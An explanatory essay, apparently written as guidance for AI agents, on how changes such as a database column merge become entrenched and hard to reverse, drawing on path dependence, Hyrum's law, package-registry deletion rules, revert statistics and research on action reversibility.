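The sixth firm prefers full names but chooses split names, and every later firm will also choose split names. Once either layout leads by three users, the other never gains another. On average, one layout reaches that lead after nine firms have chosen, and each layout is equally likely to win.

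The sixth firm would have chosen full names for a subsidy of just over 1. If 20 more firms had chosen split names first, the next firm would have needed a subsidy of more than 41. Even that would change only one newcomer's choice and would not pay to convert anyone who already used split names.

Neither layout is better overall in this run, so the lock-in does no obvious harm. Arthur also gave an example in which lock-in is harmful. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and technology B is worth 4, so everyone picks A. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 after the same number.

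In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) argued that this had happened with the typewriter keyboard. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. He called the investment in typists' skills "quasi-irreversible", since they could retrain but only at a cost. He also cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a rival layout, Dvorak, paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

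Firms may not switch even when switching would bring quick benefits. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) showed that every firm may prefer that all of them move to a new standard, yet each hesitates because it doesn't know whether the others will follow. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), they added users who arrive over time and found that a market can also switch too fast, leaving people stranded on the old technology.

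An agent should ask the firms that depend on the export file whether they would return to the old layout if all the others did, as well as whether they would return alone. Each firm might refuse to return alone but be glad to if everyone did, so an agent that asked only about returning alone could overestimate how hard a coordinated return would be.

### Whether the lock-in was a mistake

Liebowitz and Margolis disputed David's history of QWERTY in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy experiments poorly controlled and noted that August Dvorak, who held the patent on the rival keyboard, had probably been involved in them. A 1956 test for the US government found no case for retraining typists. On this evidence, people may have kept QWERTY because switching wasn't worth it.

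Their more general point, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), is that costly switching is not in itself a mistake. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- **First degree:** early events determine the outcome, but it is no worse than the alternatives. The run with the two layouts is an example.
- **Second degree:** people chose sensibly given what they knew and later learned that another choice would have been better. Switching now would cost more than it gained.
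- **Third degree:** a better outcome was feasible, and people knew enough to choose it but did not.

Only the third degree is an economic error, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare, because anyone who can see the better option can usually profit from it. In Arthur's example, the owner of technology B could pay the first adopters to choose it and recover the money later. This argument is weaker for file formats. No one could profit by paying a dozen people to switch to Makefiles without tabs, because no one owned the idea.

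Required fields look like the second degree, since the engineers who added them seem not to have foreseen the outages. Feldman's tab is harder to classify. Keeping it was a sensible choice that turned out badly if Feldman could expect only a dozen users, but an avoidable error if there was already reason to think that make would spread.

An agent therefore has to judge separately whether a change is entrenched and whether it is regrettable. A change is entrenched to the extent that R(t) has risen, and regrettable if a better option was available, given what the agent could have known at the time. The merge might be deeply entrenched after a year and still be an improvement, because full_name suits Björk Guðmundsdóttir better than the old columns did. It might also be a clear mistake on the first evening, even though an hour's work would undo it.

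Neither judgement settles whether to go back. If the old layout would be worth B more than the new one from time t onwards, going back makes sense only when

B > R(t).

A regrettable change can fail this test, as the tab requirement in Makefiles probably does. Such a mistake is easiest for the agent to prevent before it writes the first file in the new format, or to fix in the first few weeks, when only a dozen people would have to change something.

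## Why do interfaces bind their owners beyond what was promised?

A firm that loads the export file can keep using last month's copy while it rewrites its program. But a program that calls the company's API gets every answer in the current layout, so the merge affects all such programs on the same evening. After the merge, the API contract's only promise about names is that each answer will contain a text field called full_name.

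The delivery firm's programmers also see that the given name comes first in every answer they look at. So they write a program that greets customers by the first word of full_name and sorts parcels by the last. Six months later the company starts storing Hungarian names in their usual order, with the family name first. The field still contains text, so the company has kept its promise, but Nagy Anna now receives messages that begin "Dear Nagy".

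Accidental details of the merge can matter too. If the agent's script joins the two columns with a space, the entry for a customer with only one name, such as Suharto, ends in a space. A program that splits the text at the space and reads the second part finds it empty and continues. If somebody later removes the stray spaces, there is no second part and the program may crash.

### Hyrum's law

Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer, spent years changing code that much of the company relied on, and found that even the simplest change could make some distant program fail. This experience led to Hyrum's law, which also accounts for the frozen version field in TLS. According to the first chapter of *Software Engineering at Google*, a book published online by Abseil, a Google code project, an interface with enough users will have somebody relying even on its speed or its bugs, whatever the API contract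 promises.

Some arithmetic shows why the number of users matters. Suppose each client program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of relying on a particular quirk. If n clients are independent of each other, the chance that at least one relies on it is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If each client independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of relying on a particular quirk of an interface, the chance that at least one client relies on it is 1% for ten clients, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. If the interface has 50 such quirks, there is a 39% chance that at least one of ten clients relies on one of them. Programmers copy each other's code, so real clients aren't independent, and a change that breaks one program may also break others that share its code.

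Hash tables, which programs use to store items and find them quickly, are a well-documented case. The order in which a hash table lists its contents is a side effect of how it works, and Java's manual warns programmers not to rely on it. But the order stayed the same for years at a time, according to *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, a 2021 account by the Google engineer eaftan. When a new version of Java changed the order, a large company might find thousands of places in its code that relied on the old one, most of them by accident. For example, some tests passed only if another test ran first.

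In response, JUnit, a tool that runs such tests, was changed to guarantee an order that matched the old one, which made the accidental order part of the contract. Google instead changed its copy of Java to shuffle the order each time a program starts. Like the dummy values in GREASE, this makes wrong assumptions fail early. Engineers still had to report bugs to every team whose tests broke, but according to eaftan, they had to do it only once.

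### How many programs a change breaks

Most of the measurements come from code libraries, which other programs include as ready-made parts. *Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) examined Maven Central, a public store of Java libraries. Many libraries there follow *semantic versioning*, in which developers change the first part of a version number, such as from 2.4.1 to 3.0.0, to warn that a release may break existing programs. If they change only the other parts, they are promising that the release won't.

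Of 119,879 upgrades released up to 2018, 22.0% contained at least one breaking change. The share was 61.8% among upgrades released with a warning of such changes and 20.1% among those released with a promise of compatibility. Developers have become more careful, since the share of these promises they broke fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018.

Far fewer client programs would have suffered. Ochoa and colleagues sampled 15,701 cases in which a program used a library that had a newer release, and found that upgrading would break 7.9% of them. Most of the others never used the part that changed. Those that did use it usually broke. An agent can treat the risk to a client as a product of two probabilities:

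P(breaks) = P(uses the changed part) × P(breaks, given that it uses it).

For the merge, the second factor is close to one, because given_name and family_name have disappeared from the answer. The first depends on whether a client reads names. The delivery firm's program does, but a program that checks whether customers have paid may not. An agent that applied the 7.9% average to the company's clients could be off tenfold, so it needs to find out which clients read names.

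The average also leaves out much of what Hyrum's law covers. Ochoa and colleagues checked whether a compiled program would still link with the new library. Their tool can detect that a function has disappeared, but not that it now returns the words of a name in a different order. They cite a study by Mostafa and colleagues that found incompatible changes in behaviour in 76.5% of releases. Other studies they review put the share of affected clients between 2.54% and 61%, depending on the community and the method, so a rate from one study can't safely be applied elsewhere.

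Labelling part of an interface as internal doesn't stop clients from using it. Businge and colleagues, whom Ochoa and colleagues also cite, found that more than 40% of plug-ins for Eclipse, a program for writing software, relied on parts that its developers had marked as unstable or internal. When Brito, Xavier and colleagues (2018), in *Why and How Java Developers Break APIs*, asked developers about their breaking changes, several replied that clients should not have been using the affected parts, which may be fair but doesn't keep the clients' programs working.

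### Warnings that few people act on

Owners who want to remove part of an interface without suddenly breaking their clients' software usually start with *deprecation*. They mark the part as obsolete, keep it working for a while, and tell clients what to use instead. This works only if clients switch during that period.

Sawant, Robbes and Bacchelli (2019), in *To react, or not to react*, studied 297,254 GitHub projects containing 1.3 billion calls to Java functions, and found that clients' most common response to deprecation was to do nothing. Java's designers had already noticed that programmers were ignoring the warnings. A library's clients can often ignore them because they can keep using the old version. Clients of the company's API can't keep the old version, so they may pay more attention, if the warning reaches anyone who still maintains the program.

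Owners don't always follow the procedure either. *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs* (2020) cites research on Java libraries by Zhou and Walker, who found that developers often remove things without deprecating them first and sometimes bring back what they removed.

This inertia can help an agent, because it keeps a deprecation easy to reverse for a while. If the company had only deprecated given_name and family_name, and then changed its mind after a month, most clients would still be using them and would have nothing to undo. Instead, the agent removed the fields at once, which forced every client to adapt, and their new code makes the removal hard to reverse.

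### Who pays for a breaking change

The burden of a breaking change can fall on people other than the clients. In *How to Break an API*, Bogart, Kästner and colleagues (2016) interviewed 28 developers from three communities that share code and found three ways of dividing that burden.

In Eclipse, the owner of an interface bears the burden of keeping existing clients working. Under Eclipse's rules, developers must not break those clients, and plug-ins from ten years earlier often still worked. Developers add new versions of a component beside the old ones, with names like IDetailPane2 and IDetailPane3, and one function was still there more than 11 years after it was deprecated. Some interviewees complained that this practice made the code messy and drove away newcomers.

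CRAN, the main collection of packages for the statistical language R, splits the work of a breaking change between the developer who makes it and the owners of the CRAN packages it affects. The developer has to warn those owners before releasing the change. They then have a few weeks to adapt, or CRAN may archive their packages. One interviewee found the deadlines hard to fit around other work.

On npm, a collection of JavaScript packages, a package's owner can break its interface freely after raising the first part of the version number. npm lets several versions of a package coexist in one program, so clients can keep the old version for as long as they like and adapt their code when they choose to upgrade.

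These arrangements also affect how hard it is to go back. In Eclipse, the old interface is usually still there, so clients can return to it. Many npm clients never left the old version, so a reversal requires no work from them. On CRAN, every client that the change affected has adapted within weeks and would have to adapt again after a reversal. The company's API is closest to CRAN, except that its clients get no warning.

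Owners also hear about only some of the damage. Most of Bogart and colleagues' interviewees did not follow changes in the packages they relied on and waited until something broke. One npm developer compared a user who suffers without getting in touch to a tree that falls in the woods and makes no sound. An agent that received no complaints in the first week after the merge would have learned little about how many programs the change had broken.

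*When and How to Make Breaking Changes* (Bogart, Kästner and colleagues, 2021), a later survey by the same group, extended the work to 18 communities. All of them valued stability and compatibility but pursued these values in very different ways. An agent working on a shared package therefore has to look up the local rules, because it can't infer them from the community's stated values.

### Breaking changes by AI agents

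All of this evidence concerns software that people maintained. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared people with five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, using pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from public Python projects. The study used a program to check each changed file for edits that could break a client, such as a deleted function or an extra required input.

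| Kind of change | Files with a potential break, AI agents | Files with a potential break, people |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Faster performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Agents caused less breakage than people overall, but more during refactoring (reorganising code without altering what it is supposed to do) and chores (routine upkeep). If someone asks an agent to tidy a database, merging two columns is this kind of work. The person asking probably expects the interface to stay the same, whereas someone adding a feature may expect to change it.

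In the overall comparison, counting pull requests instead of files somewhat overstates how well the agents did. Of the agents' pull requests, 11.3% contained a potential break, compared with 21.18% of people's. But people's pull requests contained about 36 relevant file changes each and the agents' about five, so people had many more chances to break something.

Ferdous and colleagues checked 94 of the detected breaks by hand and agreed with the program on about 95% of them. They did not check whether any client used the deleted functions, and the program cannot detect a change in behaviour such as a new word order. The pull requests date from 2025 or earlier, and agents have improved a great deal since then. Given these limits, the results are mainly a reason to check an agent's tidying more closely than its new features.

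### Why going back breaks the interface again

Suppose 40 outside programs read names through the company's API. Ten have switched to full_name after a week, and 32 after a month. Restoring the old answer after a week breaks those ten and fixes the other 30, while restoring it after a month breaks 32 and fixes only eight. If each broken program takes two days to repair, the reversal adds 20 working days to R(t) after a week and 64 after a month, all of them outside the company.

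The eight rescued programs may also be worth less than they seem, because anyone whose program has been broken for a month has probably stopped needing it or found a workaround.

The delivery firm could save some work by rolling back too, since it presumably has a copy of its old program. But a rollback would also remove any later changes to that program, such as delivery slots added during the month. The company had the same problem with its 150,000 new customers. The firm may also have dependents of its own, such as a depot whose label printer needs the full name on one line.

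If the company restores the family_name field but leaves it blank for the new customers, even programs that nobody has touched since before the merge may fail. Their programmers may never have seen an empty family_name, because almost every customer in the old database had a value there. The company would have restored the documented interface but not the behaviour the old programs relied on.

Bug fixes can also break clients' code. One developer whom Bogart and colleagues interviewed described clients whose workarounds for a bug break when the bug is fixed. Programs can even come to depend on random behavior. Some programming languages shuffle the order of entries in their hash tables. According to Abseil, some programs use that order as a crude source of random numbers and would break if it became predictable again.

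Reporting problems quickly helps get a change reversed. Another of Bogart and colleagues' interviewees tested against unfinished versions of other people's packages and tried to report problems within a week, while the developer still remembered the change and could reverse it before the next release.

The company can avoid the second break by keeping full_name and adding the two old fields back to the response. Programs that have adapted will keep working, and most of those that haven't will start working again, but the company will have to maintain three name fields.

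### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI made a similar repair in August 2025. When it launched GPT-5, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users objected. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that it brought GPT-4o back only for paying subscribers.

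OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these users needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". OpenAI had never promised to preserve that style, but users had come to rely on it, much as the delivery firm came to rely on the order of words.

The reversal was easy for several reasons. OpenAI was still offering GPT-4o to programmers through its API, so it mainly had to put an option back in a menu. After one day, few people could have built anything that depended on GPT-4o being gone. Most importantly, OpenAI kept GPT-5 available, so bringing back the old model broke nothing for people who had already taken to the new one. OpenAI did have to keep running a model that it had meant to drop from ChatGPT.

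OpenAI tried again on 29 January 2026, announcing that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users revolted again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported, but this time OpenAI went ahead. It argued that newer models were warmer and offered more ways to adjust their style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share was low partly because OpenAI had made another model the default and limited GPT-4o to subscribers. Even 0.1% amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

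In terms of the test B > R(t), OpenAI refused mainly because of a change in B, the value it saw in the old arrangement, and not because of a high reversal cost. GPT-4o was still available through the API after February, so OpenAI could probably have put it back in the menu as easily as before. The users who missed GPT-4o would have put B much higher, but OpenAI made the decision. Some were still campaigning in October, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). One proposal asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that others could run it without OpenAI.

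OpenAI is now removing GPT-4o from the API too. It scheduled the earliest version for removal on 23 October 2026, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 for the rest. Programmers who built products on GPT-4o will have to move them to another model and check every behaviour they relied on. If OpenAI brought GPT-4o back a few months later, many of them would have no reason to switch back.

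## Which observable signs show that a change is becoming hard to undo?

Sonos had to run extensive tests to find out how hard it would be to return to its old app. Package registries, the public stores from which programmers download each other's code, make a similar judgement automatically from a few numbers. Publishing a package can be undone by deleting it, which takes one command. But deletion breaks any program that has come to need the package, so most registries limit when owners may do it.

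npm sets out its limits in its unpublish policy. Bieniek (2025), in *crates.io*, described those of crates.io, the registry for the programming language Rust. For PyPI, the Python registry, Woodruff and Challande (2024), in *PEP 763*, proposed a simpler rule.

| When may an owner delete a package? | npm | crates.io | PyPI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 72 hours of publication | If no package in the registry depends on it | Always | Always |
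| After 72 hours | If it meets all three conditions below | If it meets all three conditions below | Never, except for pre-release versions |
| Dependents in the registry | None | None | Not considered |
| Downloads | Under 300 in the past week | Under 500 for each month since publication | Not considered |
| Owners | One | One | Not considered |

The PyPI proposal was withdrawn in September 2025. The stated reason was that Python's process for such proposals might not be the right place to set PyPI's policies.

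### The removal of left-pad

npm let owners delete packages freely until March 2016. A programmer named Azer Koçulu owned a package called kik, and Kik, a messaging company, wanted the name. When npm decided in the company's favour, Koçulu deleted kik and 272 other packages without warning the people who used them. One was left-pad, a small function that adds characters to the left of a piece of text. Shortly after 2:30 pm Pacific time on 22 March, npm began to see hundreds of failed requests a minute.

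Within ten minutes another programmer, Cameron Westland, published an identical function under the name left-pad, as version 1.0.0, but many requests still failed. Babel and Atom, two popular programming tools, obtained left-pad through a package called line-numbers, which required exactly version 0.0.3. npm restored that version from a backup. The disruption lasted two and a half hours.

The following week npm limited free deletion to versions less than 24 hours old. To delete anything older, owners had to ask npm's support staff, who checked whether the removal would break other people's installations. npm later extended the limit to 72 hours. By January 2020, according to npm (2020), deletion was the most common support request, so the company turned its staff's rules of thumb into the three automatic conditions.

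### What the thresholds stand for

The longer a package has been available, the more opportunity other people have had to start relying on it. Age is a crude measure, but a registry can apply it without knowing anything about the users. The right time limit for undoing a release also depends on who is already waiting for it. According to Woodruff and Challande's survey of registries, CRAN, the R collection, allows 24 hours for a package's first release but only 60 minutes for later versions, presumably because an established package has users who install updates at once.

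The number of dependents shows how many programs would probably break, but it counts only those published in the same registry. *crates.io crate deletions*, the proposal behind the Rust rule, identifies unpublished projects as the main concern and relies on the download limit to protect them. It suggested a limit of 100 downloads a month, and crates.io adopted 500. npm justifies its own limit of 300 only by experience, so an agent shouldn't treat either registry's limit as a measured boundary.

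The period over which a registry counts downloads also matters. Suppose people download a package 10,000 times in its first month and never again. It meets npm's download condition a week after that month ends, but doesn't meet the crates.io condition until it is more than 20 months old.

The number of owners shows whether someone else has a right to object, but it has little to do with how hard it is to go back. npm explained that it preferred to be cautious because no person reviews these deletions.

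Woodruff and Challande considered using dependents and downloads to decide which PyPI packages can be deleted, and rejected both. Many Python packages compute their list of dependencies by running code, so PyPI has no complete record of what depends on what. Relying on dependents would also let anyone block a deletion by declaring a dependency. At the end of 2023, an npm package called "everything" depended on every public package in the registry, which prevented their owners from deleting them. A package with few downloads may still be critical to its users.

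### Counting indirect dependents

Babel's developers did not need to have heard of left-pad to depend on it. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt has a term for this kind of dependence, *generative entrenchment*: a feature is harder to change the more later features depend on it. Wimsatt and Schank (2004), in *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, draw an organism as a network of nodes, with an arrow from each part or process to whatever it affects. In its simplest form, the measure is

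GE(x) = the number of other nodes that one can reach from x by following the arrows.

In one example network, the connection from node 5 to node 3 leads no further, while the connection from node 16 to node 13 leads on through nodes 19, 14, 17 and 5 to node 3. Losing the connection from 16 to 13 would do more damage, although each connection is a single arrow.

An agent can draw the same kind of network for the merged name column. Suppose it looks like this:

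- full_name → export file, API response
- export file → accounts spreadsheet, insurer's import program
- accounts spreadsheet → invoice run → annual tax report
- API response → delivery firm's program → label printer, tracking page

Suppose the agent has also reformatted the phone column, which five internal reports read. Nothing else reads those reports.

| Changed item | Direct dependents | All dependents |
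|---|---|---|
| full_name | 2 | 9 |
| Export file | 2 | 4 |
| API response | 1 | 3 |
| Phone column | 5 | 5 |

The phone column looks more than twice as entrenched as full_name if the agent counts only direct dependents, but full_name has nearly twice as many dependents in the full count, which includes indirect ones. To get the full count, the agent lists everything that reads the changed item, then everything that reads those things, and so on until it finds nothing new. It counts each dependent once, even if several paths lead to it.

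In the simplest models that Wimsatt and Schank discuss, the chance that a change turns out to be an improvement falls exponentially with the number of nodes downstream. The chance that a reversal breaks nothing falls similarly. If each dependent independently has a 90% chance of coping with a reversal, the chance that all cope is 81% for two dependents (0.9²) but 39% for nine (0.9⁹).

In practice, dependents aren't independent of each other, and some shield others from a reversal. If the delivery firm's program always puts the name on one line before passing it on, a reversal won't affect the label printer. Wimsatt and Schank expect modularity (parts that interact little) and redundancy to reduce entrenchment in this way. The full count therefore shows how far damage could spread through the known network, but the actual damage may be much smaller.

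The count also doesn't show how many dependents have adapted. Everyone who relies on a new package arrived after it was published, but the name columns already had nine dependents before the merge, and on the first evening a reversal would help all of them. The agent can use the network to estimate how large R(t) might become, but it has to find out which dependents have switched to full_name to know how large R(t) already is.

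A change's age is an unreliable substitute for that check, and some evidence for this comes from biology. *Historical contingency and entrenchment in protein evolution under purifying selection* (2014) simulated proteins that changed one amino acid at a time. It compared the harm from reversing a change immediately with the harm from reversing it after later changes, which is close to comparing R(0) with R(t). Reversal became more harmful on average, but the upward trend appeared in only 60% of the individual changes, so age was a poor guide to any particular one even in this simple setting.

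### What an agent can and cannot see

For the customer database, an agent with ordinary access could read five signs.

| Sign | Where to look | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rows written since the change | Creation dates in the customer table | Edits to older rows |
| Calling programs | Access log of the API | Programs that have not run since the log began |
| Copies exported | Log of the nightly export | Copies that recipients made |
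| Teams affected | Records of who maintains each program | People who use the file by hand |
| Whether users can be contacted | Addresses registered with the API | Addresses that nobody reads |

The number of new rows is the most reliable of these, because the database records every one. It also matters whether the agent can reach the users, because it could then ask whether they have adapted and arrange for everyone to go back together. Publishing a notice is not enough to reach them. Codecov deleted its Python package in April 2023 after a long deprecation period, and many users were still surprised, according to Woodruff and Challande. The warnings had appeared in automated build logs, where few people saw them.

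Private copies are the largest gap in what an agent can observe. npm's *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!* explains that several thousand mirrors, which are copies of the registry run by other people, receive each new package within two or three seconds. So a programmer who publishes a password by mistake has to change it, even if they delete the package a minute later. In the customer database example, sending 30 nightly files to ten recipients makes at least 300 copies, and the agent can't tell how many more the recipients have made.

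Private programs are just as hard to see. npm gave the invented example of a package, superfoo, that has no dependents in the registry, although a consultancy has built its clients' software on it for years. Manual routines leave even less trace. If a clerk opens the export file every Friday and copies family names into a letter, the log records at most that somebody opened a file.

Some programs also run too rarely to appear in a log. If a program runs once a year on an unknown date, the chance that a log covering w days includes a run is

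w / 365.

A log that covers one week has about a 2% chance of recording a job that runs once a year, and a log that covers a month has about an 8% chance. The program that prepares the annual tax report would probably be missing from a month's log, and an agent would be wrong to treat its absence as evidence that nobody needs the old columns. A database index, a structure that speeds up searches, may also look unused because the searches that need it are rare.

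Usage counts can be too high as well. Bieniek (2026) reported in *crates.io* that bots, scrapers and mirrors caused a steady background of downloads even for unpopular packages. The registry now counts only requests from Cargo, the tool Rust programmers use to install packages. But a firm with its own mirror might download a package once for hundreds of programmers. An agent needs to know how a usage count is produced, since a sudden change may only mean that the counting method changed.

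### How often people go back, and when

R(t) matters only if somebody will want to undo the change, so an agent also needs a *base rate*, the share of comparable changes that people later reverse. Most of the evidence comes from program code. *Characterizing and identifying reverted commits* (Yan, Xia and colleagues, 2019) reports that developers reverted 3,171 of 125,241 commits (2.53%) in ten open-source Java projects, with rates ranging from 1.21% to 4.66% between projects.

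Yan and colleagues counted a commit as reverted if a later one named it in Git's standard revert message or exactly undid its changes to at least one file. This count includes some partial reversals but misses changes that people undid by hand with slightly different code, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues (2016), in *Why are Commits Being Reverted?*, had earlier found revert rates of 1% to 5% in six projects, two of them proprietary. The median delay before a revert ranged from 1 to 35 days across the projects. Yan and colleagues mention delays of up to 811 days, and warn that by the time developers revert a commit, many others may depend on it.

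The agent can use these delays to choose which values of t to consider. After 35 days the customer database has 175,000 new customers, and after 811 days it has more than four million.

The base rate of reversal can differ tenfold depending on which past changes are used for comparison. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) compared patches (small corrections) to the core of the Linux operating system. Developers later reverted 2.81% of the patches that people wrote without special tools, 0.27% of those that fixed warnings from a checking tool, and 0.32% of those that a program generated from known patterns. Among reverted patches, the median delay was 250 days for the warning fixes and 20 days for the generated patches.

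For changes by AI agents, *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) measured a related quantity, the share of merged pull requests that later needed a fix. Of 4,505 merges by five agents, 22.9% had a possible follow-up fix, but only 4.5% had a verified one. Within the same repositories and over the same period, an agent's merge was about 1.6 times as likely as a person's to need a verified fix. A follow-up fix usually corrects a change rather than reverting it, so these figures are a better measure of how often agents make mistakes than of how often people undo agents' work.

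There is no base rate here specific to merging the name columns. A figure of 2% or 3% is a reasonable starting point, but it comes from commits of every kind, and most of those are probably easier to reverse than a merge in a table that gains 5,000 rows a day.

### Changes that nobody reverts

A low revert rate may mean that most changes are good or that bad ones are hard to remove. If people revert only changes they regret, then

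P(reverted) = P(regretted) × P(people can afford to go back, given that they regret it).

If people regret 2.5% of changes and undo all of them, the revert rate is 2.5%. The rate is the same if they regret 25% but find only a tenth of those practical to undo. In the second case, out of 1,000 changes, people would revert 25 and keep 225 that they regret.

This is a form of *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a whole group by the cases that remain. An agent that learned from revert records alone would rate more entrenched kinds of change as safer. For example, it might find that people hardly ever reverse column merges and conclude that merges are safer than edits to a program, when the reason is that merges become too difficult to reverse.

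Wimsatt and Schank's simulations show how this can happen. In Stuart Kauffman's earlier model of gene networks, losing any one useful connection did as much harm as losing any other, and random mutation removed nearly half of the useful connections. When Wimsatt and Schank made the harm grow with the number of nodes downstream, about half still disappeared, but almost all of those lost were connections that little depended on. The entrenched connections survived because losing them did more harm, but their survival was not evidence that a different network would have worked worse.

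The evidence from tool-warning patches in Linux is ambiguous in the same way. Developers rarely reverted them, perhaps because the patches were good. But the median delay of 250 days suggests that some problems were found late, when reverting may have taken more effort than it was worth.

Recent changes are harder to judge because people have had less time to revert them. Yan and colleagues left a gap of three months between the last commit they studied and the end of their data, long enough for most reverts but not for one that takes 811 days. *Who Finishes the Job?* used a method that gives each merge its own observation time, so a merge from ten days ago counts as evidence only about the first ten days. This corrects for short observation, but it can't distinguish a change that people like from one that has become too hard to undo.

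Reverts aren't a reliable sign of regret either. In Yan and colleagues' data, only 1,223 of the 3,171 reverted commits (39%) had introduced a defect, according to the program they used to check. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) does not use reverts as a main measure of agents' work because they can also come from redesign or routine maintenance.

An agent can also look for signs that people regret a change even though nobody has reverted it. Feldman regretted the tab in Makefiles, which was never reverted, and teams at Google kept filling required fields with dummy data long after they had stopped needing those fields. In the customer database, the equivalent would be other teams' programs that split full_name back into two parts. If several teams have each written their own rule for splitting the name and none has asked for the old columns, they probably miss the columns but no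 longer expect to get them back.

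## How can an agent turn the signs into an estimate?

Before it merges the name columns, the agent can learn that the customer table gains 5,000 rows a day, that nine programs, files and routines depend on the columns, and that people revert perhaps 2% or 3% of code changes. It still has to estimate the reversal cost from these figures. Researchers have developed several ways to judge whether an agent could undo an action. None of them produces R(t), but the agent can use parts of most of them in its estimate.

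### Searching for a way back

*Automated planning* is the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from one state of a system to another. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, gave a general definition of reversibility in these terms. Suppose that taking action a in state s leads to the state a(s). The action is reversible for a set of states S if, for every s in S where the agent can take it, there is a sequence of actions π such that

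π(a(s)) = s.

The sequence that undoes an action can be different for each starting state. If one sequence works for all of them, the action is *uniformly* reversible. People who write a down migration hope for this, because they write one script to work whatever the tables contain.

*On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* restates a theorem that one sequence can reverse an action from every possible state only if neither the action nor the sequence touches anything that the action's preconditions leave unspecified. Suppose a tool changes a customer's status to "closed". If the tool accepts only customers whose status is "active", an agent can always undo the change by setting the status back to "active". If it also accepts "suspended" customers, no single undo step works for every customer, so someone has to record the old status.

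Finding out whether a reverse sequence exists is as hard as planning. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) notes that the problem is PSPACE-complete for actions with predictable effects. A program can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description, but every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. The paper proves that the problem is EXPTIME-complete if actions have uncertain effects and the agent wants a guaranteed way back from all of them, which makes exponential time unavoidable in the worst case.

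Reversibility is even harder to decide for actions with parameters, such as "merge the names of customer x". The later paper by Morak and colleagues shows that no program can decide in general whether such actions are reversible, because the condition that defines the starting states may be any sentence of first-order logic. If the list of customers is fixed, a program can decide it but may need exponential memory.

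These are worst cases. An agent working with a few dozen kinds of database operation will often find a reverse sequence quickly. Researchers have already used such checks in cloud management to warn users about permanent changes, according to Med and colleagues.

For the merge, the definition is a bigger problem than the running time because it requires a return to exactly s. A search on day 90 would still classify the merge as reversible, but the sequence it found might be to restore the snapshot from the first evening, which would delete 450,000 customers. The agent can avoid this by setting the planner's goal as a table that has the two old columns and every current customer. Any plan that reaches this goal includes thousands of steps in which a person settles a name, and the agent can then estimate how long each of those steps will take.

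### Learning from experience

A robot usually has no complete description of its surroundings to search. Researchers in *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, have therefore tried to train programs to estimate reversibility from experience. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to do a task and to return to where they started. While learning to return, the program also learns Q_reset(s, a), a prediction of how well a return would go after action a in state s. If the reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, Q_reset is the predicted probability of getting back.

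Whenever the prediction fell below a threshold, the program abandoned the action and went back to the start. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task.

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, found a method that needs no practice at returning. They define an action's degree of reversibility within K steps as

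φ_K(s, a) = the highest probability, over all ways of behaving, of being back in s within K steps of taking a.

Whether a change can be reversed is hard to compute directly, but an agent can estimate it from the order of events. A classifier is trained on pairs of observations from the agent's history to predict which came first. If the agent goes back and forth between two states, each comes first about half the time, and the classifier does no better than chance. If a vase is always whole before it is broken, the classifier predicts that order with confidence, and the agent treats breaking the vase as irreversible.

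In one test, an agent had to cross a simulated lawn where stepping on the grass spoiled it permanently. The agent rejected any action with a low estimated reversibility. It learned to reach its goal without spoiling any grass, even during training, but it learned more slowly.

Grinsztajn and colleagues proved that the estimate is at least half the probability of return under the agent's current behaviour. A very low estimate therefore shows that the agent seldom returns, but that may be only because it never tries.

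A classifier trained on event order can mistake a preference for irreversibility, which is a serious weakness for databases. Suppose the records of many companies show name columns being merged but hardly ever split again. The classifier would treat merges as irreversible, even if people could have split the columns again but preferred them merged. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce the problem by relying on agents that keep varying their behaviour, which is easy in a game but not in other people's databases.

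*Learning to Undo* (2025) raises a different objection, that the classifier compares only observations within a fixed window of time and so can miss a way back that takes longer than that. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, add that it can't recognise a trap in which nothing moves. Once an object has fallen out of a robot's reach, the later observations look the same in forward or reverse order. The merged column is similar, because the table's structure stays the same from day to day while the merge becomes harder to undo.

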